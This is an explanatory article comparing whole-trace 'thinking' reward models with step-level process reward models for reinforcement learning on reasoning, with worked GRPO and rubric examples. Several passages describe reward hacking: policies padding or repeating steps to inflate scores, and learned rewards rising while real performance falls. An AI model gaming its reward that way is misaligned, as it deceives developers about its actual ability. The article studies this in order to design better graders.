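# Thinking reward models that score a whole chain of reasoning on several criteria

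## What a thinking reward model does

A thinking reward model is a language model that grades the reasoning another language model writes while working towards an answer. It gives the whole text one score based on several criteria, such as whether each step follows from the one before and whether the text repeats itself. Developers use the score mostly in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, and a thinking reward model adds a reward for the reasoning.

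A thinking reward model grades the reasoning trace, which is everything another model writes before its answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a prompt template to tell the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, so a program can separate them. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the answer as short and usable, and the trace as longer and more tangled, with the model trying approaches, reconsidering and revising, usually with no quality control on the result.

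*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. A grader that reads the trace therefore judges a written argument, which may not match what happened inside the model.

### Two routes to the same answer

*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows why such a grade is useful. SophiaVL-R1 is a model with seven billion parameters that answers questions about images as well as text. One of its training problems shows a parallelogram ABCD and asks for y, with the options 3, 6, 10 and 13.

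In one response, the model confuses lengths with angles. It reads 59 degrees off the figure as the size of an angle, sets 3y − 8 equal to 59 and gets y = 22.33, which is not close to any of the options. It then restricts y to whole numbers, looks for the nearest option and chooses 6 (option B), although the nearest is 13. In another response, the model uses the fact that opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal length, sets 3y − 8 equal to 10, gets y = 6 and also chooses B.

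Both responses chose B, the correct answer, so a program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key gives both full marks. The thinking reward model gave the first trace 0.2 and the second 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With only four options, a model can easily guess the right answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces, such as multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, among the loopholes that let a model earn reward by chance. Models can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning in other ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts one small model's correct but badly reasoned solutions into six types. In one type, the "miracle steps" of the title, the model completes a crucial step, or reaches the answer itself, by a move that human annotators could not connect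 to anything before it.

### Scoring the answer, the steps or the trace

An outcome reward is a score based only on the final answer. If a problem has one right answer, a verifier (a program or model that checks the final answer) compares the response with the answer key. For code, the verifier can run the program against test cases. Fan and colleagues use a different scoring rule for each type of task: an exact match for numbers, a matching letter for multiple choice, the rate of wrong words for reading text in images, and overlap with a reference text for free-form answers. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers often use a model to rate the final answer. That rating is still an outcome reward because it doesn't depend on the trace.

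A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the trace. To train one at OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) showed human labellers model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, split into steps. One problem was to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The first step of the solution defines the numerator as x, the second gives the denominator as 3x − 7, and the third sets up the equation. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM learned from these labels to predict how likely each step is to be correct.

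Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to compare whole solutions. A solution with ten steps, each rated 0.95, scores about 0.60. A PRM can therefore also give one score per solution, but that score estimates only the chance that the solution contains no bad step.

A thinking reward model produces its number, the thinking reward, from a single reading of the whole trace. The instructions that Fan and colleagues wrote for grading list five criteria:

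- logical soundness: each step follows from the previous one
- correct reasoning: the methods suit the problem, and the facts are right
- error identification: the grader looks for flaws, unsupported assumptions and wrong steps
- language consistency: the trace stays in one language
- redundancy: the trace avoids repetition and irrelevant steps

The instructions then ask for one score between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, with no explanation. They also tell the grader to judge the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the answer is right.

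In this literature, "holistic" means that the grader gives one judgement of the whole trace. The criteria are usually in the grader's instructions or in the labels it was trained on, and the grader does not return a separate score for each. As a result, nobody can tell from a score of 0.2 whether the trace failed on logic, facts or repetition.

Zhang and colleagues use a different method to get a single number for each trace. They prompt a general language model, the judge, to compare two traces on four criteria and merge the four verdicts into one overall preference. They then train their thinking reward model on these preferences to score individual traces. They kept only traces with correct answers in the training data, so that the reward model would learn about reasoning quality and not repeat the verifier's check of the answer.

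The exception among the main systems is the Thinking Checklist Reward, from *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A judge model rates the trace separately on each item of a checklist written for that particular question, using a five-level scale from 2 to 10, and a formula averages the ratings. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a method for evaluating models, similarly averages four marks from 1 to 5 that a judge gives for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Separate marks are easier to inspect, but a model trained with the checklist reward still receives one combined number for each response.

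### How a score changes the model

The model being trained is called the policy, to distinguish it from the model that grades it. Most work on thinking rewards trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO removes that network and instead compares each response with others to the same question.

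For every question the policy writes a group of G responses. Fan and colleagues used groups of 8, and DeepSeek used 16 for R1. Each response i receives a reward r_i, and the advantage of a response is the distance of its reward from the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the parallelogram question four times. The two responses described above pick the right option, and the other two pick a wrong one. With an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

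| Response | Outcome reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation, picks 6 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Gets 22.33, picks 6 anyway | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Picks 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Picks 13 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO limits how much the policy gains from any one large change and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

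Under an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. The line where the model confuses a length with an angle therefore gets the same +1 as the correct use of the parallelogram's sides. If all four responses had picked B, every reward would equal the mean, so all four advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, even if the traces differed greatly in quality.

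Adding a thinking reward gives the two correct responses different totals before the advantages are computed, so the sound one gets a higher advantage. The reward does not identify which line was at fault, because the whole response still shares one advantage. A PRM can, because it scores each step. In the step-scored version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones, so advantages can differ within a response.

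### How common flawed but correct reasoning is

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured how often cases like the parallelogram one occur. They call a response a flawed positive if its answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. They ran three models, with 7 billion, 70 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on a set of mathematics problems and had the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B check the reasoning. Between 20 and 40 percent of the responses with correct answers were flawed positives.

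When Ding and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, its accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30 percent. They then treated flawed positives as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up with clearly higher scores on a competition mathematics test. Their explanation is that a weak model can hardly produce a fully correct solution, so rewarding flawed positives helps early in training and hurts only later.

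Stronger models make such mistakes too, though the figure is lower in the one study of recent systems. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a reasoning error. They counted any false claim as an error, even if the answer didn't depend on it, so the share of correct answers without a valid argument may be much smaller.

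The two studies don't establish a trend, because they used different problems and different graders. Ding and colleagues relied on one model's judgement, while Yeadon and colleagues combined physicists' labels with a debate between two models. Even in the second study, the physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79 percent of the time, and any human or machine grader of reasoning faces similar uncertainty.

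### From step labels to whole-trace scores

Researchers were interested in grading reasoning before the current training methods existed. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar results in grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels (800,000, on 75,000 solutions). They tested their PRM by best-of-N selection, sampling N responses and keeping the one the grader scored highest. The selected answers were right on 78 percent of 500 test problems. On 234 recent questions from science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choices among 100 solutions were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM only as a selector and deliberately did not train a policy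 on its scores.

DeepSeek took the opposite approach in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It trained the model with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format, and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The traces grew longer and began to include self-checking that no one had asked for, but they were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. *STRIDE* (2026) describes answer-only reward as still the usual choice in GRPO and warns that redundant or spurious reasoning can earn it.

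DeepSeek considered learned graders for reasoning tasks, including ones that score answers and ones that score steps, but rejected both kinds because of reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, in one DeepSeek run with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse.

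*VeriGate* (2026) notes that a PRM carries the same risk. A thinking reward model does too, because it is also a learned grader. In May 2025, Fan and colleagues accepted this risk and added a thinking reward to the rule-based outcome reward. The thinking reward came from a small grader trained on scores that a larger model had assigned. They scored whole traces rather than steps partly because a policy can exploit step scores by repeating valid steps or inserting empty ones. To limit hacking of their own grader, they gave its scores less weight when they looked unreliable and as training went on. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

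Two more systems followed that year. In February, Zhang and colleagues published a grader for science and mathematics reasoning based on what they call the ME² principle. It judges the efficiency and effectiveness of both the trace's overall structure and its individual steps. In July, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to open-ended requests, where no verifier can check whether an answer is right. *GPRM* (2026), a step-level scorer from November, judges each step using the question and all the earlier and later steps. This gives it some of the context that had been the whole-trace grader's advantage.

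## Choosing between whole-trace and step-by-step scoring

Much of the case for scoring whole traces comes from complaints about process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an influential list of these complaints in an appendix on failed attempts.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, the policy will learn to hack a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found PRMs good at reranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra compute. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) also reports that step rewards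 help less in training than in choosing among samples.

DeepSeek added that its failures do not show that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. Whole-trace graders can be hacked too, so the choice depends more on the two difficulties with steps.

### Where one step ends

PRMs often take their step boundaries from the layout of the text. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both split the text at blank lines. This suits a tidy worked solution better than a reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* prints part of a trace in which the model solves √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation, all correctly. It then writes "Wait, wait", returns to the original equation and squares it again. The restart could be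 a useful check or a waste of text, and a grader that has read only up to that point can't tell which. GPRM partly avoids this problem because it also reads later steps when it scores each step.

Zou and colleagues tested how well an existing PRM scores reasoning traces. They took 1,000 problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model, and had a 72-billion-parameter PRM score every step. The average scores for the two sources overlapped heavily, but they separated more clearly when the same PRM scored only the written-up solutions that followed the traces. Zou and colleagues think this is because PRMs had learned from polished solutions, whereas traces branch, go back and revise. If so, the overlap is due to the training data as much as to step-by-step scoring. The PRM they trained on traces did separate the two sources, although telling two models apart is weaker evidence than telling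 good reasoning from bad.

Step boundaries can also follow the meaning of the text. Zhang and colleagues split a large collection of traces at blank lines, find the words that most often begin a block, and use those words to set better boundaries. A language model then links each step to the earlier steps it builds on, and a program merges each unbranched run of steps into one unit. They use these steps only to prepare training labels for their whole-trace grader, which reads traces without step boundaries once trained.

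In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a video question-answering model to mark its own steps by putting each one inside tags. During reinforcement learning, a response gets no reward if its tags are badly nested or it has too few or too many steps.

Step scoring with such rules may limit how a model reasons. Fan and colleagues argue that rigid steps reduce flexibility and generalisation, especially on general tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first showing it worked examples because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would keep the model from finding better ones. Wu and colleagues' results provide a little evidence for this. After the fine-tuning on tagged steps, average accuracy on four video benchmarks fell from 56.3 to 53.8 percent, and reinforcement learning then more than made up the loss. But fine-tuning can lower accuracy for other reasons,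 and a PRM that splits the text into steps afterwards imposes no format. Whole-trace graders can restrict reasoning too, because a criterion against irrelevant steps lowers the score of a trace that explores a dead end, even if the dead end helped the model find the solution.

### Whether a step is right

Having people label each step is expensive, particularly in fields such as law and medicine, so developers usually label steps automatically. One method is to ask a stronger model to label them. Another, called Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and records how often it reaches the right answer. Wu and colleagues use this success rate directly as a reward, without training a process reward model (PRM).

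The success rate measures whether the model can still solve the problem from that point, not whether the step is correct. If the model makes a mistake but usually corrects it later, most continuations succeed and the wrong step gets a high score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this as a conflict between the estimate and what a PRM should learn. Its method lowers the labels of steps that got too much credit because of later self-correction, then trains the PRM in rounds designed to tolerate the remaining noise. In best-of-N selection, the resulting PRM improved accuracy by 3.2 to 5.6 percent over the baselines.

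PRMs can also be too harsh on traces that recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues explain that the usual training method stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is also wrong. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, they found that 15.3 percent of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. PRMs were particularly bad at recognising these solutions as correct, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. However, some of these solutions never repaired the mistake and reached the answer by luck. A thinking reward model should mark those down, so the test counts some desirable strictness as failure.

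The most thorough comparison of the two approaches also comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained four graders from the same base models, two to grade whole solutions and two to grade steps. In each pair, one grader returned a number directly and the other wrote out its checking first. The whole-solution graders learned only from whether the final answer was right, but they still relied on the reasoning. Their performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

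In mathematics, a grader that scored each step directly beat one that scored the whole solution directly. Across 14 subjects, from law to physics, the two were about equal. Two other graders wrote out their checking. Of the four, the one that wrote out its checking of whole solutions did best overall, and the one that did so for steps was the weakest.

This last result matters because written checking is a common reply to the objection that steps are hard to judge. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trains PRMs to write a long verification so that they can use more computation on a hard solution. Lee and colleagues trace the weak results outside mathematics partly to the training data. They kept a written check only if all its verdicts matched the step labels, which was rare for long traces. The filter left 94,156 examples for the step grader, compared with 171,780 for the whole-solution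 grader, and most of the lost examples had long traces. Better labels and a looser filter did not fix the problem.

Long traces also cause trouble because grading errors add up. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps, independently of each other. In a trace of 50 sound steps, the chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under assumptions about how the grader's errors vary and correlate, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's combined score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while for a whole-solution grader it stays below a fixed bound. In their experiments, both step graders got worse than the whole-solution graders at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones as traces grew longer. When they used the graders to choose among samples, longer traces were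 strongly associated with a smaller benefit for the step grader that wrote out its checking (a correlation of −0.61), but barely for the one that scored directly (−0.06).

Open-ended requests pose a more basic problem for step-by-step scoring, because a step may be neither correct nor incorrect by itself. If a user asks for a short, polite refusal of an old friend's wedding invitation, "mention the travel costs" is such a step. Liu and colleagues argue that the value of such a trace lies in whether it takes account of the user's intent, the constraints and the trade-offs, which may be spread over the whole text. Their checklist lists things the trace should consider, regardless of which step considers them. A step grader could still check the facts and sums, though these may have little to do with what makes the final response good.

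### One trace, several totals

Even perfect step scores still have to be combined into a score for the whole trace. In an invented six-step trace, the model drops a minus sign at the third step and corrects it at the fourth. A PRM scores the steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The table compares this trace with a four-step version without the mistake, and with a padded version with six extra trivial steps scored at 0.99 each.

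| Way of combining | No mistake (4 steps) | Mistake and correction (6 steps) | Same, padded (12 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 3.8 | 4.8 | 10.7 |

The product and the minimum give the trace almost the same score as if the model had never corrected the mistake. The mean penalizes the mistake less, but the policy can raise it by padding the trace. The sum is the worst choice, because it ranks the trace with the mistake above the clean one and more than doubles when the policy adds steps that do nothing.

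Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the mean and the last step's score when they used PRMs to choose among finished samples. That result may not hold for training, because the samples came from models that had never trained against the PRM. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to add whichever kind of padding raises its score.

Wu and colleagues limit padding by averaging over at most six steps. They also add a small bonus, up to a fixed maximum, for using more than the minimum number of steps. Using the lowest step score instead of the average removes any gain from padding, but then one wrong verdict determines the whole score.

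A whole-trace grader could score the repaired trace more sensibly. It could accept the conclusion because the fourth step fixes the third, and deduct a little for the detour, giving perhaps 0.8. It could then score the padded version lower for redundancy, whereas padding raises the mean and sum of the step scores. But it might not do this, and a score of 0.8 might equally mean that the grader missed the dropped sign and deducted points for the wording.

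### Crediting the right part of a response

The strongest reason to score steps is that the scores show where a trace went wrong, and the step-scored version of GRPO can use this information. Suppose the step scores in the group have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding up the normalised scores from each step to the last gives the six-step trace these advantages:

| Step | Score | Normalised score | Advantage |
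|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.10 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| 4 (correction) | 0.90 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 0.95 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| 6 | 0.95 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

With step-by-step scoring, training would make the mistake less likely and the correction more likely. A thinking reward would give all six steps the same advantage, so the policy would need many traces to learn that dropping a sign lowers the score. This signal gets weaker for each step as the trace gets longer.

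Step credit is still imprecise. The second step is correct but gets a negative advantage because the mistake that follows lowers its advantage. Padding can also make training reinforce the mistake. If the policy adds six steps scored at 0.99 to the end, and the group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, each added step raises the advantage of every earlier token by 0.76. The mistake's advantage then rises from −1.2 to about +3.4.

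Some systems that score individual steps still lose this precision. Wu and colleagues average the steps' success rates into one process reward per response, and GRPO then computes one advantage from the total reward. A response with a wrong answer can still get some reward for good early steps, but every token in it gets the same advantage. The method also takes a lot of compute. With four responses per question, up to six scored steps per response and four continuations from each step, the policy may have to generate as many as 96 continuations for one question.

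Step scores should also make a grader easier to audit, since a reviewer can check the lowest-scoring step first. But an ordinary PRM doesn't explain its scores, and *Process Reward Models That Think* lists limited interpretability among the weaknesses of these models. A whole-trace grader can give separate scores for each criterion or written reasons. How easy a grader is to audit depends on what it outputs as well as on whether it scores steps or whole traces.

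### Designs in between

Zou and colleagues' ReasonFlux-PRM scores both the steps and the trace. To create training targets for the steps, they combine three measures:

- alignment: how similar in meaning the step is to the matching step of the written-up solution
- quality: how logically sound a judge model (such as GPT-4o) considers the step in its context
- coherence: how close the step is to the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces

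A softmax function turns the three values into weights, so the highest value gets the largest weight. As a result, a step with poor logic can partly make up for it by staying on topic. The alignment measure also assumes that the trace and the solution have the same number of steps, which is a poor fit for traces that branch and backtrack.

The target for the whole trace tests the strategy behind it. The judge model extracts a template of the general approach, a policy model follows the template to solve the problem N times, and the share of correct answers becomes the score. A trace with a good plan and a careless slip can therefore still do well on this part. The trained PRM predicts both kinds of score, and a formula adds the average of its T step scores to its trace score, with a weight α:

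$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{r}_t^{\text{step}} + \alpha\,\hat{r}^{\text{final}}$$

In GRPO, the reward for the response is (1 − β) times the outcome reward plus β times this combined score. GRPO turns this reward into one advantage for the whole response, so the policy update no longer reflects which steps were wrong. Because the formula averages the step scores, trivial steps can still raise the reward if they score above the average.

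*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one unit, called a thought, and credits each thought separately. The invented trace above has three thoughts: two correct steps, the mistake, and the correction with the two steps after it.

He et al. use the policy's comments to find mistakes. If the final answer is right, a language model looks for the place where the policy identifies an error, finds the earliest step responsible, and checks the steps in between. If the answer is wrong, the language model finds the parts of the trace that the written-up solution relies on and treats those as flawed. Both tasks require understanding the solution more than solving the problem. The method seems to work with weak checkers. When He et al. replaced a 32-billion-parameter checker with a 4-billion-parameter one, the trained policy's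 average accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points.

In a response with the right answer, tokens in correct thoughts keep their advantage from the outcome reward. Tokens in incorrect thoughts lose α times the share of the group's responses that were correct. Suppose half were correct, α is 1, and the outcome advantage is +1. Then the tokens in the thought with the dropped sign get +0.5 and all the others get +1. The penalty grows as the policy gets better at the problem, so the policy has more freedom to explore on hard problems. In a response with the wrong answer, tokens in the parts that led to that answer keep their negative advantage, and the rest get zero.

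Adding trivial correct steps to a thought changes none of these values, so the method doesn't reward padding. It doesn't penalize padding either, because it judges only correctness. He and colleagues also count every reflective step in a correct solution as correct to avoid discouraging self-correction, so needless rechecking isn't penalized. They report that the correctness checks are unstable and need several model calls per response.

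The attention process reward model in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole trace, despite its name. It scores the policy's internal activity during writing rather than the text. Its inputs are the hidden states (the numbers that represent each token inside the network) and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. A network of about 46 million parameters groups the tokens into a small set of learned concepts, builds a graph of the connections between them and outputs one score. During training, the system subtracts the group's average from this score, multiplies the difference by a constant and adds the same amount to the advantage of every token in the response.

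Han and colleagues train this scorer to rank traces with correct answers above traces with wrong ones, and real attention maps above scrambled copies, without any labels for reasoning quality. To test whether the score reflects quality anyway, they had the language model GLM-5.1 rate whole solutions for coherence, conciseness, repetition, valid steps and overall quality. Among solutions with correct answers, the correlation between the score and the overall rating was 0.40 for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.36 for one with 4 billion, so the score reflects some aspects of quality besides correctness, but only loosely. The scorer might help with traces whose text doesn't reflect the underlying computation, but a judge that reads only text can't show this.

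### When to use which

Step scoring works best on short solutions that divide naturally into steps and have reliable labels, as in much of school and competition mathematics. It is also better for finding errors or guiding a search. In reinforcement learning, it is worth the extra labelling mainly if the algorithm gives different steps different advantages and the developer has prevented the model from earning more reward by padding its solutions. If the available checker can follow a solution but can't solve the problem, merging steps into longer "thoughts" is a reasonable compromise.

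Lee and colleagues recommend whole-solution grading as the safer choice for long traces with frequent corrections, mixed subjects and noisy labels. Their graders learned to predict correct answers, so the advice applies to graders with several criteria only by analogy. However, the reasons for it, unclear step boundaries and errors that add up, apply to both.

A grader's speed depends more on whether it writes out its checking than on whether it scores steps or the whole solution. In Lee and colleagues' tests, graders that returned a number directly took about 0.0005 seconds per solution, whether they scored steps or the whole. Writing out the checking took 0.031 seconds for the step grader, which stops at the first error, and 0.057 seconds for the whole-solution grader. In reinforcement learning, where the grader has to score every response the policy generates, a hundredfold slowdown can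 make written checking impractical.

A developer needs to score the whole chain of reasoning for open-ended requests, and for qualities such as relevance and economy that depend on the rest of the trace, even if a PRM also checks individual steps.

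## Writing the criteria

Before scoring whole traces, a developer has to write down what counts as good reasoning. These criteria and the rules for turning them into a score make up a rubric.

### Where the criteria come from

Fan and colleagues drew the five criteria of SophiaVL-R1 from errors a model made during GRPO training. One of their examples is the parallelogram problem. In another, the model has to find an angle α in a figure of stacked triangles. It first calculates that α is 150 degrees, then rejects that value, and finally adds 30 and 45 to get 75, the right answer. Fan and colleagues present this as a failure of both logical soundness and error identification. Their trained grader still gave the trace 0.7, the score for minor errors in their instructions.

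Criteria written from one model's errors fit that model. Another model may never mix languages, for example, and may make errors the criteria don't cover.

Zhang and colleagues instead started from two general distinctions, between overall structure (macro) and single steps (micro), and between efficiency and effectiveness. Combining the two gives the four ME² criteria.

*ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) trains models to follow instructions with hidden conditions. An instruction might ask for as many sentences as a cube has faces, so the model has to work out that it needs six. The researchers build each instruction from a graph of reasoning steps, which also gives them a reference chain of reasoning. GPT-5 scores the model's trace by comparing it with this reference and adding up points from a fixed list.

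Liu and colleagues derive the criteria for the Thinking Checklist Reward from preferences between answers. They give GPT-4o a question with a better and a weaker answer, and it lists what the better answer covers and the weaker one omits.

| Rubric | Basis | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaVL-R1, Fan and colleagues | Errors seen in training | Logical soundness, correct reasoning, error identification, language consistency, redundancy | One number from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
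| ME², Zhang and colleagues | Two general distinctions | Efficiency and effectiveness, each for the overall structure and for single steps | Four verdicts on a pair of traces, which the judge merges into one preference |
| ImpRIF, Yang and colleagues | A fixed list of points, with a reference chain for each instruction | Logicality (0.2 each): no redundant logic, no contradictions, no obvious gaps, clear decomposition, structured organisation. Correctness: restating and analysing the request (0.2), checking or self-reflection (0.2), no obvious factual errors or complete departure from the request (0.2), more detail with moderate exploration (0.4) | Two sums from 0 to 1, then their average |
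| Thinking Checklist Reward, Liu and colleagues | A better and a weaker answer to each question | Three to seven items written for that question | A mark from 2 to 10 for each item, then the average |

### The four ME² criteria

Finding the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and a length of 6 can illustrate all four criteria. The width is 4, so the area is 24. The failures below are invented. Each trace still reaches 24 because Zhang and colleagues compare only traces with correct answers.

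- Macro-efficiency: the structure is well organised and avoids unnecessary branches and rechecks. A trace fails if it finds 24, then starts again with an equation, then again with a table of widths, and learns nothing new.
- Macro-effectiveness: the structure is coherent and stays on the problem. A trace fails if it finds the width, turns to the length of the diagonal without saying why, and then announces the area.
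- Micro-efficiency: single steps avoid redundancy. A trace fails if it writes "The width is 4. So the width should be 4. Okay, 4."
- Micro-effectiveness: single steps are valid and consistent with each other. A trace fails if it writes 20 − 12 = 6 and then halves the result to get 4.

Efficiency here covers useful checking as well as brevity. Under the macro-efficiency instructions, a complete lack of checking counts as a weakness if the problem is complex enough to need it. Under the micro-efficiency instructions, reflections that catch errors earn credit.

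The judge reads a different version of the trace for each level. For the macro criteria, it gets one-sentence summaries of the trace's parts, with tags that show where the reasoning branches and merges. For the micro criteria, it gets the full text of the main path to the answer, without the side branches.

The summaries seem to help because structure is hard to see in plain text. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same judge the same instructions with unprocessed traces, it rated 232 of 1,497 pairs as ties, although the full method had found a consistent winner in all of these pairs. However, the judge cannot see a calculation error in a side branch when it rates the single steps. It can still detect the error at the end, when it reads both complete traces along with the four verdicts.

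### Overlaps and conflicts

Three of SophiaVL-R1's five criteria, "logical soundness", "correct reasoning" and "error identification", concern whether the reasoning is right. A step that doesn't follow from the one before is both a logical flaw and an error, so "logical soundness" and "error identification" are nearly the same criterion. In the parallelogram problem, mistaking a length for an angle could count as a fault under all three.

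The overlap would matter a great deal if the judge marked each of the five criteria 0 or 1 and a formula averaged the marks. A trace could then lose three marks for one wrong step and score 0.4, while a trace full of repetition would lose one mark and score 0.8. This might be the right balance, but the developer would have chosen it by accident. Fan and colleagues ask for a single score, so nobody can tell whether the judge counted the wrong step once or three times.

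The ME² instructions also overlap. The micro-effectiveness instructions penalize redundant statements, which micro-efficiency already covers, so a wordy trace can lose two of the four comparisons for the same fault. The micro-efficiency instructions also reward traces that justify each transition with explicit mathematics or logic, which is the subject of micro-effectiveness.

ImpRIF gives a trace 0.2 for having no redundant logic and 0.4 for more detail with moderate exploration. These criteria are in tension. A trace can meet both, since exploring an alternative is not the same as repeating a point, but the judge has to decide how much exploration is moderate. If the policy can't learn where that limit is, it scores higher by writing too much than too little. In the average of the two sums, detail and exploration are worth 0.2 and avoiding redundancy only 0.1, so a model that adds both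 exploration and repetition still gains 0.1.

The points for "correctness" also depend little on whether the reasoning is correct. Only 0.2 of the 1.0 is for avoiding obvious factual errors, half the points given for detail. The rest rewards habits that may help a model get things right, such as restating the request and checking the result. This makes more sense for the instructions in ImpRIF than it would for mathematics, because a model that doesn't restate a long instruction can easily miss a condition.

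Rubrics for different tasks can also conflict. *CoGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026) trains models to propose a research method for a given goal, with a short passage of reasoning before each step. One of its criteria rewards explicit discussion of alternatives, limitations and uncertainties, while Zhang and colleagues treat unnecessary hedging as a fault. "This coating might not survive salt water" is useful in a research plan, but "the width might be 4" is filler in a geometry problem. A developer therefore can't safely reuse a rubric for another task without rereading each criterion.

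### How the rubric changes the ranking

Consider another invented problem. An adult ticket costs 12 euros and a child's ticket 7, and the task is to find the price for two adults and three children. Trace A is short:

> Two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24. Three children pay 3 × 7 = 21. The total is 24 + 21 = 45.

Trace B takes longer to reach the same answer:

> I need the total price for two adults and three children. The adults pay 24 and the children pay 21, so the total is 45. Let me check: 24 + 21 = 45. Another way: five tickets at 7 cost 35, and each adult adds 5, which makes 45. So the adults pay 24, the children pay 21, and the total is 45.

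Under ImpRIF's list of points, a judge could reasonably score them like this:

| Points | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| No redundant logic | 0.2 | 0 |
| No contradictions, no gaps, clear decomposition, structured organisation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Logicality | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Restates and analyses the request | 0 | 0.2 |
| Checks the result | 0 | 0.2 |
| No obvious factual errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| More detail with moderate exploration | 0 | 0.4 |
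| Correctness | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Trace B scores clearly higher, and it still would if it added, as an aside, that 45 is an even number. That false claim would lower its correctness score by 0.2 and its average to 0.8.

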